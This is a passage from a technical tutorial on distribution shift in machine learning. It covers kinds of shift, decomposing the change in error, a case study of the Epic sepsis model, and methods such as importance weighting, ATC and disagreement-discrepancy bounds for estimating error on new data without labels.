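| Information criteria (penalties for complexity) | −0.031 → 0.026 | 0.007 → 0.062 | −0.085 → 0.133 |
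| Parameter norms and margins | −0.055 → 0.002 | 0.070 → 0.029 | −0.048 → −0.037 |
| Simple baselines (such as parameter count) | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.008 → 0.016 | −0.013 → −0.113 |

Measures of sharpness, optimisation and calibration still rank models somewhat better than chance on corrupted pictures, and for Network in Network they do so even though they failed on clean pictures. But most of the correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.1 means that, ties aside, a measure orders about 55% of pairs of models correctly. The only substantial correlation for calibration, 0.355 (about 68% of pairs), comes from a single architecture. The results also depend on which training setting varies. For Network in Network, many measures did no better than chance when the learning rate changed, but were much more reliable when the weight decay changed.

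Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to pick one run from each of 26 sets of candidates. They scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the run with the smallest gap under Q and 1 for the run with the largest. A measure of sharpness scaled by the distance the parameters had moved in training had the lowest average regret, 0.132, followed by the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input, at 0.135. Accuracy on clean held-out images had an average regret of 0.178, and a random choice 0.394. The intervals for the two leading measures overlap widely with the interval for clean accuracy, so the study gives no firm reason to prefer them to an ordinary validation set.

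The ranking includes only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01. The researchers did not fix this threshold in advance, and some comparisons change without it. A small gap also doesn't imply good accuracy under Q, since a network that does poorly on both training and corrupted pictures has a small gap too. The correlations were generally weaker when the researchers measured the drop from clean test accuracy instead of training accuracy. The first version of the paper also covered shifts between natural image collections, but the revised version limits its conclusions to these three architectures and to artificial corruptions and perturbations of CIFAR-10.

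## Diagnosing a mismatch between training and evaluation data

When a model does well on held-out data but badly in use, its developers need to know what changed. If the new inputs are unlike the old ones, training on more examples of the new kind may be enough. If the same inputs now have different labels, the old training data are misleading, and collecting more of them won't help.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

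A distribution over pairs (x, y) determines how often each input occurs and how probable each label is for a given input. Covariate shift changes only how often each input occurs ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). The classifier with groups A and B in the first section is an example, provided that an input reveals its group, because group B became more common but the label probabilities for each input stayed the same.

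Concept shift is a change in the label probabilities for a given input. A model trained on house sales from 2015 is subject to concept shift in 2025 because the same house now sells for a different price.

Label shift changes how common each class is, but not the distribution of inputs within each class. Suppose that in every season 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If 20% of a clinic's patients have flu in winter, a patient with a fever has flu with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If only 2% have flu in summer, the probability falls to 0.016/(0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. Label shift therefore usually changes both the distribution of inputs and the distribution of labels given the inputs.

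### Two terms for the change in error

Let r_P(x) be the model's expected loss on input x when the label comes from P, and r_Q(x) the same when the label comes from Q. The target error minus the generalisation error is then

$$R(h,Q)-R(h,P)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,r_P(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,r_P(x)}_{\text{changed inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[r_Q(x)-r_P(x)\big]}_{\text{changed labels}}$$

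In the two-group example, the error rose from 5.8% to 22% with no change in the labels, so the input term is 16.2 percentage points and the label term is zero. If the labels in group B also change, so that the classifier errs on 50% of that group instead of 40%, the target error becomes 27%. The input term is still 16.2 points, and the label term is 0.5 × 10, or 5 points.

We could also have changed the labels before the inputs. Group B is 5% of the cases under P, so the label term would then be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points and the input term 20.7 points. Both decompositions are correct and sum to 21.2 points. A claim that changed labels caused 5 points of a drop is therefore incomplete unless it includes the input distribution used for the average.

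The terms can have opposite signs. In the flu example, a rule that predicts flu whenever there is a fever is wrong for 12% of patients in winter and 10.2% in summer. Changed inputs lower the error by 3.5 percentage points, and changed labels raise it by 1.7. The overall error falls slightly even though the share of flu predictions that are correct drops from 67% in winter to 14% in summer.

Error can also rise because the new cases are harder. A simulation in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) compares a predictor trained on the source distribution with one computed from the target distribution. The shift can't harm the second predictor, but its score still changes with the target distribution. Suppose the best possible rule errs on 3% of group A and 35% of group B. Its overall error, the Bayes risk, is then 4.6% under P and 19% under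 Q, so the harder task accounts for 14.4 points of the 16.2-point rise in error. The classifier's excess risk rises only from 1.2 to 3 points, and a better model could reduce the error under Q by at most those 3 points.

### What goes wrong when the distributions differ

A confidence interval computed from held-out examples from P is still valid after the shift, but only for the error under P. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for the target error if the test examples come from Q. Even 100 labelled examples from Q, with 22 mistakes, give an interval from 8.4% to 35.6%, which is wide but excludes an error of 5.8%.

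A mismatch can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose a second classifier errs on 7% of group A and 15% of group B. Its error under P is 7.4%, higher than the first classifier's 5.8%, but its error under Q is 11%, half the first classifier's 22%. The second classifier has the lower error whenever group B makes up more than about 10.7% of the cases.

This reversal also shows why more training data need not help. If a learner can return only these two classifiers, it may return the second by luck when the training set from P is small. With a million examples it will almost certainly return the first, which has lower error under P but twice the second's error under Q. More data from P do help if the hypothesis class contains a rule that works for both groups and the training data cover both. A million examples include about 50,000 from group B, compared with 500 in a set of 10,000. *On Grokking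 and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) gives conditions, for squared loss and training by gradient flow, under which a single training run generalises under one evaluation distribution and fails under another. It also proves that, in general, we cannot tell from training behaviour alone whether a model will generalise.

Models with equal generalisation error can also have different errors under Q. A third classifier that errs on 5.8% of each group matches the first one under P, but its target error is 5.8% instead of 22%. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from P. They retrained networks, changing only the random seed. Scores on ordinary test sets were nearly the same, but scores on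 stress tests, such as corrupted photographs, varied much more.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, built a small language-model example in which the reason is easy to see. They trained a Transformer, the usual type of network for language models, on strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the numbers match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt that begins "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero under P, and what the model does with it doesn't affect the log loss under P.

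Reizinger and colleagues found that, on prompts of this kind, the model still made the numbers match 43.7% of the time. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term, based on helpful data for one and poisoned data for the other. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the first model, but their rates of matching were very different. This proves that the test loss doesn't determine this behaviour. Because the extra training deliberately pushed the models apart, the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary training runs would differ.

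Developers who find a mismatch must also decide what they want from a model. If the two groups will be equally common in use, they should prefer the second classifier. If the proportions could be anything, they may want to compare the highest error in any group (worst-group error), which is 40% for the first classifier and 15% for the second. If they plan to train the model further on new data, its present error may matter less than how quickly it will learn. Reizinger and colleagues point out that two networks with different parameters can make identical predictions, yet one may need much less data for fine-tuning. They conclude that research on language models should replace average risk with goals closer to the application.

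### Detecting changed inputs

The first check is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which needs no new labels. The classifier trains on part of a mixture containing equal numbers of each, and its accuracy is measured on the rest. If the two sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat 50% except by luck. In the two-group example, when only the group proportions have changed, the best strategy is to guess "old" for every A and "new" for every B, which is right 72.5% of the time. With 1,000 held-out inputs the margin is ±4.3 points, so the shift is easy to detect.

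A classifier trained to tell training data from evaluation data may pick up differences that have no effect on the model. If a clinic buys new scanners that print a logo in the corner of each image, the classifier can reach 100% accuracy even if the diagnostic model ignores the corner completely. Accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the two datasets match either, since the classifier may be too weak or the sample too small to find a difference.

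A two-sample test gives a p-value for the hypothesis that old and new inputs have the same distribution. The analyst chooses a measure of difference, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which for a single numerical feature is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the shares of old and new inputs below the threshold. The analyst then shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Testing features one at a time can miss changes in how they combine. For example, patients' ages and weights may each have the same distribution as before, even though the older patients are now the heavier ones.

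The p-value is also a poor measure of the size of the problem. With a million inputs on each side, a rise in group B from 5.0% to 5.1% gives a p-value of about 0.001, but it raises the two-group classifier's error by less than 0.04 percentage points. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe the same problem in monitoring. Labels often arrive late or never, so teams track changes in the data, but they can't tell from a detected shift how it affects the model. Leest and colleagues also note that a fault in the data pipeline can cause the same shift as a real change in the population. Their method reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known labels and measures the model's performance on the altered data. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates of current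 performance and of the gain from a repair.

None of these checks can detect concept shift from inputs alone. In a two-class problem, two evaluation distributions can have the same inputs but opposite labels. A classifier with 22% error on one then has 78% error on the other. Any method that uses only old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs receives the same information in both cases, so it must give the same error estimate, which will be wrong by at least 28 percentage points in one of them. Ruling out such a shift requires labelling new examples or having a good reason to believe that the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed.

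### Attributing the loss to inputs or labels

With some labelled examples from Q, developers can estimate how much each kind of change contributes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from a difficulty with the two-term formula: r_P(x) is undefined for inputs that never occur under P. They therefore compare labels only on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common under both P and Q. If p and q are the input densities, the density of S is

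$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The change in error then has three terms, two of them for inputs:

$$R(h,Q)-R(h,P)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S r_P-\mathbb{E}_P r_P}_{\text{inputs, }P\to S}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[r_Q-r_P\big]}_{\text{labels}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q r_Q-\mathbb{E}_S r_Q}_{\text{inputs, }S\to Q}$$

It isn't possible to sample from S directly, but the classifier that tells old inputs from new ones can be used to weight the existing examples, much like the importance weights in the next section. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, each old example's weight is the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new example's weight is the probability that it is old. Inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct set therefore get little weight. The weighted average of the losses on old examples estimates the error under S with the old labels,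 and the same average over new examples estimates it with the new labels.

In the version of the two-group example where the error on B rises to 50%, S is about 88% A and 12% B. The three terms are 2.6, 1.2 and 17.4 points. The label term, 1.2, lies between the 0.5 and the 5 found earlier because S contains more of group B than P but less than Q.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on predicting employment from US census data. They built the shifts themselves, so they knew the right answers.

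| Training data | Evaluation data | Main source of the loss | Remedy | Accuracy under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | Labels | Add education as an input | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | General population | Inputs, mostly S → Q | Train on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | General population | Inputs, with a larger P → S term | Reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |

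A large label term may mean that the model is missing a variable, as the Maryland case shows. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment. If the model doesn't receive education as an input, people with the same inputs have different chances of a job in the two states. Adding education turns much of that difference into covariate shift, so the kind of shift depends partly on which variables the model receives. Similarly, the shift in the two-group example would count as concept shift if the inputs didn't reveal the group.

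Cai and colleagues also used the method to explain why domain-adversarial training did no better than ordinary training on new satellite images. This popular technique for adapting models trains a network to represent old and new images so that a classifier can't tell them apart. It reduced the loss from changed features, but the loss from changed labels given those features grew.

The method's main limitation is that it needs labels from Q. There can be too few to train a new model, but there must be enough to estimate averages. The label term leaves out inputs that occur only under Q, and if P and Q hardly overlap, too few examples receive substantial weight. Cai and colleagues admit that the division between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary.

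### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages organs, and patients do better when treated early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of software for patient records, sells a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Epic developed and validated the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

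Studies of such models usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63 after testing the model on 38,455 hospital stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that test, at an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

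The two tests also defined sepsis differently, so the new patients and hospital may not explain all of the difference in results. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic took its labels from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies, so the same patient could have different labels in the two tests. They also excluded scores from after an intervention. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the clinically useful one.

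*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults in the same hospital system. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those from before the first blood culture order. These differences can't come from a change of hospital. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the later records reflect their suspicions. A hospital that wants an early warning needs the earlier predictions to be accurate, but they were hardly better than chance.

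Differences between hospitals also matter. In the data Patel and colleagues collected, the AUROC in one study ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, and the pooled value over three studies was 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. But to catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first used a threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first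 version.

Even for the second version, the score depends heavily on what counts as one case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86 when they used only each patient's highest score before onset, and 0.62 when they used every prediction. A hospital therefore has to check that the label, the time of prediction and the unit of analysis are the same before it compares a reported score with performance in use.

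### Transferability in biology

*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), a Perspective article in PLOS Biology, describes the same problem for image models. Its clearest example is a network trained on over 3 million camera-trap pictures of animals from 18 studies across the United States. The network was about 97% accurate on data from its training domain, but as low as about 36% on other data sets from the same region. So a large and varied training set did not guarantee good results at new sites. The article also cites work on bird flocks, in which the models with the best scores on standard vision metrics were not the most accurate when researchers checked their results by hand.

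O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also claim that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. Their evidence is too thin to support this, because they cite a handful of striking failures from other people's work and don't count how often test scores do carry over. The 36% is also the worst result for that network. Their practical advice is still sound. They recommend that researchers publish their test images, state the conditions under which they expect the accuracy to hold, and offer tools that let users run a model on their own labelled pictures. A few hundred labelled pictures from a user's own cameras would be a better guide to the model's performance on those cameras than a much larger test set from elsewhere.

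### When a mismatch makes learning easier

Developers who can choose their training data can sometimes get a lower target error by not copying the evaluation distribution. Suppose Q is half group A and half group B, and a learner's error is 10/n on group A and 1,000/n on group B, where n is the number of training examples from that group. With 10,000 examples split evenly, the target error is 10.1%. With 909 from A and 9,091 from B, it falls to 6.05%, because extra examples reduce error more on the harder group.

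Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing When Learning Boolean Functions*, proves that a mismatch can even make an otherwise infeasible learning task feasible. Earlier work had shown that some fixed learning methods do better with mismatched data, but a better method might have removed the advantage. He therefore allows the best polynomial-time learner for each training distribution. His proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

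The construction uses functions that assign 0 or 1 to strings of n bits. Each function has a secret key, also n bits long, and anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient learner can do much better than guess, even after seeing many random inputs with their labels. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each function on just n special inputs, so that their labels are the bits of the key. If Q is uniform over all strings, these inputs have a total probability of n/2ⁿ, which for n = 100 is less than 1 in 10²⁸. A learner trained on data from Q will practically never see one. But if the training data consist only of the special inputs, about 500 draws are enough on average to see all 100 of them. The learner can then read off the key and compute the function everywhere.

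The result depends on the limit on computing time. Without that limit, a learner could find a good function from a reasonable number of examples from Q by trying every key. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the construction relies on a few inputs that are far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural ones exist.

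## Estimating error on new data without new labels

Labels for new data often arrive late or cost too much, even when inputs are plentiful. We can still estimate the error on Q using labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, but every method needs an assumption about how P and Q differ.

### Importance weighting

If covariate shift is the only change, the old labelled examples still show correctly how the model does on each kind of input. They just contain the kinds of input in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by counting each old example more, or less, according to how common it is under Q. Write p and q for probabilities (or densities) under P and Q. Multiplying and dividing by p gives

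$$R(h,Q)=\sum_{x,y}q(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(h(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

The ratio w is the importance weight. Under covariate shift, the label probabilities for a given input are the same in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. This leaves w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which depends only on the inputs and requires no labels from Q. Shimodaira (2000) used these weights to fit statistical models under covariate shift, and they can also be used to estimate the error of a model that is already trained.

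Nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for something like a photograph, but we only need their ratio. University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) obtains it from the classifier that tells old inputs from new ones:

1. Train the classifier on equal numbers of old and new inputs to output g(x), the probability that input x is old.
2. Give each held-out labelled example from P the weight w(x) = 1/g(x) − 1.
3. Multiply each example's loss by its weight, and average.

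Step 2 works because an input x in this mixture is old with probability p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which equals 1/(1 + w(x)). The classifier therefore has to give accurate probabilities, which is harder than getting most of the tags right. If it gives an input a 0.99 probability of being old when the correct value is 0.98, the weight is about half what it should be.

In the two-group example from the first section, P is 95% A and 5% B, and Q is half and half. The weights are 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 for group A and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for group B. Take 1,000 labelled examples from P, with 38 mistakes among 950 inputs from A and 20 mistakes among 50 from B. The weighted error is

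$$\frac{38\times 0.526+20\times 10}{1000}=\frac{20+200}{1000}=22\%$$

This is the correct target error, although none of the labels came from Q.

The estimate is much noisier than 1,000 examples would suggest, because half of the total weight rests on 50 of them. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same variance if the loss were equally variable everywhere:

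$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{950\times 0.526^2+50\times 10^2}\approx 190$$

The 1,000 examples therefore have an effective sample size of only about 190. This figure is optimistic because the loss varies most in group B, which has the large weights. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for 190 labelled examples from Q. If group B made up 1% of P instead of 5%, its weight would be 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40.

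### Inputs that the training distribution never produces

Suppose a fifth of Q is a third group, C, which never occurs under P, and the rest is still split equally between A and B. The weighted average over the old examples is now 0.4 × 4% + 0.4 × 40%, or 17.6%. The target error is 17.6% plus a fifth of the error rate on C, so it is between 17.6% and 37.6%. No weighting of the old examples can narrow this range, because none of them belongs to C.

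The average weight on the old examples should be close to 1, so the value of 0.8 here is a warning sign. Many programs divide by the sum of the weights, which would give 22% and hide the problem. To conclude anything about C, we need an assumption that lets us apply what we learn from other inputs. *Lecture 4* gives the example of a linear model, which can be trusted far from its training data if the true relationship is linear, but notes that it rarely is in practice.

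With images, the overlap can fail because of irrelevant details. The scanner logo from the previous section has no effect on the diagnostic model, but it would give all the old scans weights near zero. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested a version that weights examples only by the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own prediction. Overlap is then rarely a problem, but the method now assumes that the error rate at each confidence level is the same under P and Q.

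### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, each class looks the same as before and only the class proportions change. The correct weight is then q(y)/p(y), the ratio of the proportions. We can count the classes among the old labels, but q(y) has to come from the unlabelled inputs. To find it, we measure on old data how often the model predicts each class j when the true class is k. These rates carry over to Q, so the share of new inputs for which the model predicts j must be

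$$\Pr\nolimits_Q(h(x)=j)=\sum_k \Pr\nolimits_P(h(x)=j\mid y=k)\;q(k)$$

We can observe the left-hand side without labels. With as many equations as classes, we can solve for q(k).

In the flu example, the rule "fever means flu" predicts flu for 80% of flu patients and 10% of the others. In summer, 11.4% of patients have a fever. If q is the share of summer patients with flu, solving 0.114 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) gives q = 2%, which is the true share. The weights are 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 for flu patients and 0.98/0.80 = 1.225 for the others. The weighted error is 10.2%, which is again correct.

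An analyst who assumed covariate shift would have weighted the same records by fever instead, giving an estimate of 8.5%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example, with two bell curves, to prove that no method can be right under both assumptions, because the old labelled data and the new inputs are identical in the two cases but the errors on the new data differ.

The equations only have a solution if the model's outputs differ between classes. When the outputs are similar, dividing by the small difference between them amplifies sampling noise. With 1,000 summer patients, the share with a fever has a standard error of 1.0 point. Dividing by a difference of 0.7 gives the estimated flu share of 2% a standard error of 1.4 points.

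The correction also fails if the mix of inputs within a class changes. Suppose another virus spreads in summer, and 20% of patients without flu now have a fever. The share of all patients with a fever rises to 21.2%. The formula assumes that any such rise comes from more flu, so it gives a flu share of 16% instead of the true 2%. The estimated error is then 11.6%, while the true error is 20%.

The same algebra applies when a language model marks other models' answers. Suppose a comparison with human marks shows that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts 62% of the answers on a new set of questions, the accuracy there is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction. In its simulations, accuracy on the new questions was 50%, and the corrected estimate stayed unbiased as accuracy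 on the human-marked calibration questions ranged from 25% to 75%. Most rival estimators depend on assumptions that fail when the two accuracies differ. But the simulations held the judge's error rates fixed, so they don't test whether a real judge's error rates stay the same on a new kind of question.

### Average and thresholded confidence

Importance weighting and label-shift correction rely on an assumption about the data. Other methods estimate error from the model's outputs on the new inputs, which requires an assumption about the model instead.

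**Average confidence**, the simplest method, estimates the error as 1 minus the model's mean confidence on the new inputs. The estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on average under Q, meaning that its mean confidence equals its accuracy. Developers can calibrate a model on held-out data from P, usually by temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. That constant may not be right for Q.

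Suppose the two-group classifier is 96% confident on group A, where it is right 96% of the time, and 90% confident on group B, where it is right only 60% of the time. Its average confidence under Q is 93%, so the estimated error is 7%, but the true error is 22%. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns of this kind of failure in radar, where detectors tend to become overconfident when the echoes differ from those in training.

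A variant called **difference of confidences** starts from the known error under P and adds the fall in average confidence from P to Q. It assumes the model is overconfident by the same amount on both. In the example, average confidence falls from 95.7% to 93%, so the estimated error under Q is 5.8% + 2.7% = 8.5%.

**Average thresholded confidence** (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, works as follows. Take held-out labelled data from P and find the threshold t such that the share of examples with confidence below t equals the error rate:

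$$\Pr\nolimits_{x\sim P}(s(x)<t)=R(h,P),\qquad \widehat{R}(h,Q)=\Pr\nolimits_{x\sim Q}(s(x)<t)$$

Here s(x) is the confidence, or another score such as the negative entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. If the model gets 580 of 10,000 held-out examples wrong, t lies just above the 580th-lowest score. If 1,900 of 10,000 new inputs score below t, the estimated error is 19%. ATC assumes that right answers below the threshold and wrong answers above it are equal in number under Q, as they are under P, so the estimate can be correct even if some of those 1,900 predictions are right.

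Garg and colleagues prove that the balance holds in a simple model of a misleading shortcut, where one feature always indicates the right class and a second matches it in most of the training data. For a linear classifier that uses both features, ATC estimates accuracy correctly no matter how often the second feature matches the first in the new data. But ATC can overestimate accuracy if the range of the reliable feature shrinks.

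In the two-group example, the true error is 22%, but ATC's estimate can be much too low or much too high. If confidence scores have the same distribution in both groups, the share below the threshold doesn't change and ATC estimates 5.8%. If every score in group B is lower than every score in group A, the threshold lies just above all of group B's scores and ATC estimates 50.4%.

### Disagreement between models

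In 2021, Jiang and colleagues proposed training a second model on the same data with a different random seed, and using the share of new inputs on which the two models disagree as the estimated error. If 80% of training runs predict "cat" and 20% predict "dog" for each picture in a set, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If 80% of these pictures are cats and 20% are dogs, a single run is also wrong 32% of the time. The method assumes that the votes across runs are calibrated in this way under Q.

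Estimating error from the disagreement between training runs fails when the runs make the same mistakes. If every run labels blond men as not blond because most blond people in the training pictures were women, the runs agree on pictures of blond men and the estimated error on those pictures is zero. The method also doubles the compute needed for training.

Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on image and text data. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on P. The ATC column uses negative entropy. The last two rows are for data sets whose new pictures belong to the same broad classes as the training pictures but to different subclasses.

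| Evaluation data | Weighting by confidence | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted pictures | 10.2 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews by other writers | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
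| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC is the best method in every row, but an average error of 18 points is too large for most decisions. Disagreement does badly on the Amazon reviews. Both models there started from the same pretrained language model, which may have led them to the same mistakes.

### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

An estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and none of the methods above indicates when its estimate is too low. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore derive an upper bound instead. Their idea is to look for a plausible labelling of the new inputs on which the model would do badly. For any other classifier h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

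$$\Delta(h,h')=\Pr\nolimits_Q\big(h(x)\ne h'(x)\big)-\Pr\nolimits_P\big(h(x)\ne h'(x)\big)$$

If h′ is the true labelling function y\*, the two disagreements are the model's error rates, so R(h, Q) = R(h, P) + Δ(h, y\*). The second term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a "critic", a classifier trained to agree with h on old inputs and to disagree with it on new ones. The critic is linear, and its input is either the network's internal features or its logits, the scores it computes for each class just before turning them into probabilities. The bound rests on one condition:

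$$\Delta(h,y^*)\le\Delta(h,h')$$

In words, the critic must find at least as large a rise in disagreement as the true labels produce. Since the true labels are not chosen to make this particular model fail, and the critic is, the condition is plausible. If it holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$R(h,Q)\le \hat R_P(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}}$$

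The hats mark averages over n_P held-out labelled examples from P and n_Q held-out inputs from Q. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Its factor of 4 appears because each old example contributes to two of the averages, so it can move the sum twice as far as it would through one average. Suppose a model errs on 6% of 10,000 old examples, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old inputs and 21% of 10,000 new ones. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 6% + (21% − 2%) + 3.4% = 28.4%.

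Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic with a loss that encourages disagreement. The loss is high when the critic's score for the model's predicted class exceeds its average score for the other classes. It led to larger discrepancies than losses from earlier work, and so to a more cautious bound.

Tests of the bound used 11 image data sets. Some shifts were artificial, such as frost or pixelation on CIFAR-10 pictures. The natural shifts were to satellite images from later years, tissue slides from other hospitals, drawings instead of photographs, real objects instead of computer renderings, and new kinds of animal or object. Networks were trained in the ordinary way and with methods that adapt to unlabelled target data, and δ was set to 0.01. The table shows how often the true error was no higher than the predicted one, and the average absolute error of the prediction in percentage points. In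 each cell, the first figure excludes networks trained with the domain-adversarial method, and the second covers only those networks. Confidence optimal transport compares the model's predicted probabilities on new inputs with the old labels, and estimates the error from the smallest change that would turn one set into the other.

| Method | True error not above the prediction | Average error of the prediction |
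|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% / 3% | 10.9 / 10.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 17% / 2% | 10.6 / 10.8 |
| ATC | 29% / 13% | 6.7 / 8.5 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 26% / 17% | 7.0 / 8.1 |
| Bound, critic on features | 100% / 100% | 28.1 / 19.2 |
| Bound, critic on logits | 99% / 75% | 14.9 / 9.5 |
| Critic on logits, no Hoeffding term | 76% / 43% | 8.9 / 6.4 |

An estimator that was too high as often as too low would score about 50% in the middle column. ATC scores 29%, so it usually overestimates accuracy, and when it does, the average error is 8.2 points. The bound with a critic on logits almost always holds for ordinary training, but its predictions are more than twice as far from the truth as ATC's. The safer version, with a critic on all the features, is off by 28 points.

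Rosenfeld and Garg expected the failures under domain-adversarial training, which is designed to prevent old and new inputs from being told apart. A critic that agrees with the model on old inputs and disagrees on new ones would tell them apart, so the training suppresses such critics even when the labels really have changed. A low bound on such a network's error is therefore weak evidence that the error is low.

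Users could also make the rival methods more cautious by adding a constant to every estimate. An appendix to *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* tries this, choosing the constant on all but one data set and testing it on the one left out. With a target of 95%, ATC's estimates are then at least as high as the true error 94% of the time, and they are off by 15.0 points on average, about the same as the bound. Optimal transport also reaches 94%, and its estimates are off by 14.0 points on average. A safety margin therefore recovers most of the bound's advantage, provided that labelled examples of other shifts are available. However, when ATC with its margin still underestimates the error, it does so by 8.8 points on average, against 0.1 for the bound.

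The same appendix uses the true labels to check the condition itself. Among shifts with at least 500 test examples, the condition holds with near certainty in 56% of cases for critics on features and 26% for critics on logits. The other cases are undecided. A user without labels from Q can't run this check, and has to assume the new shift is like the ones tested.

### Tests on a wider range of shifts

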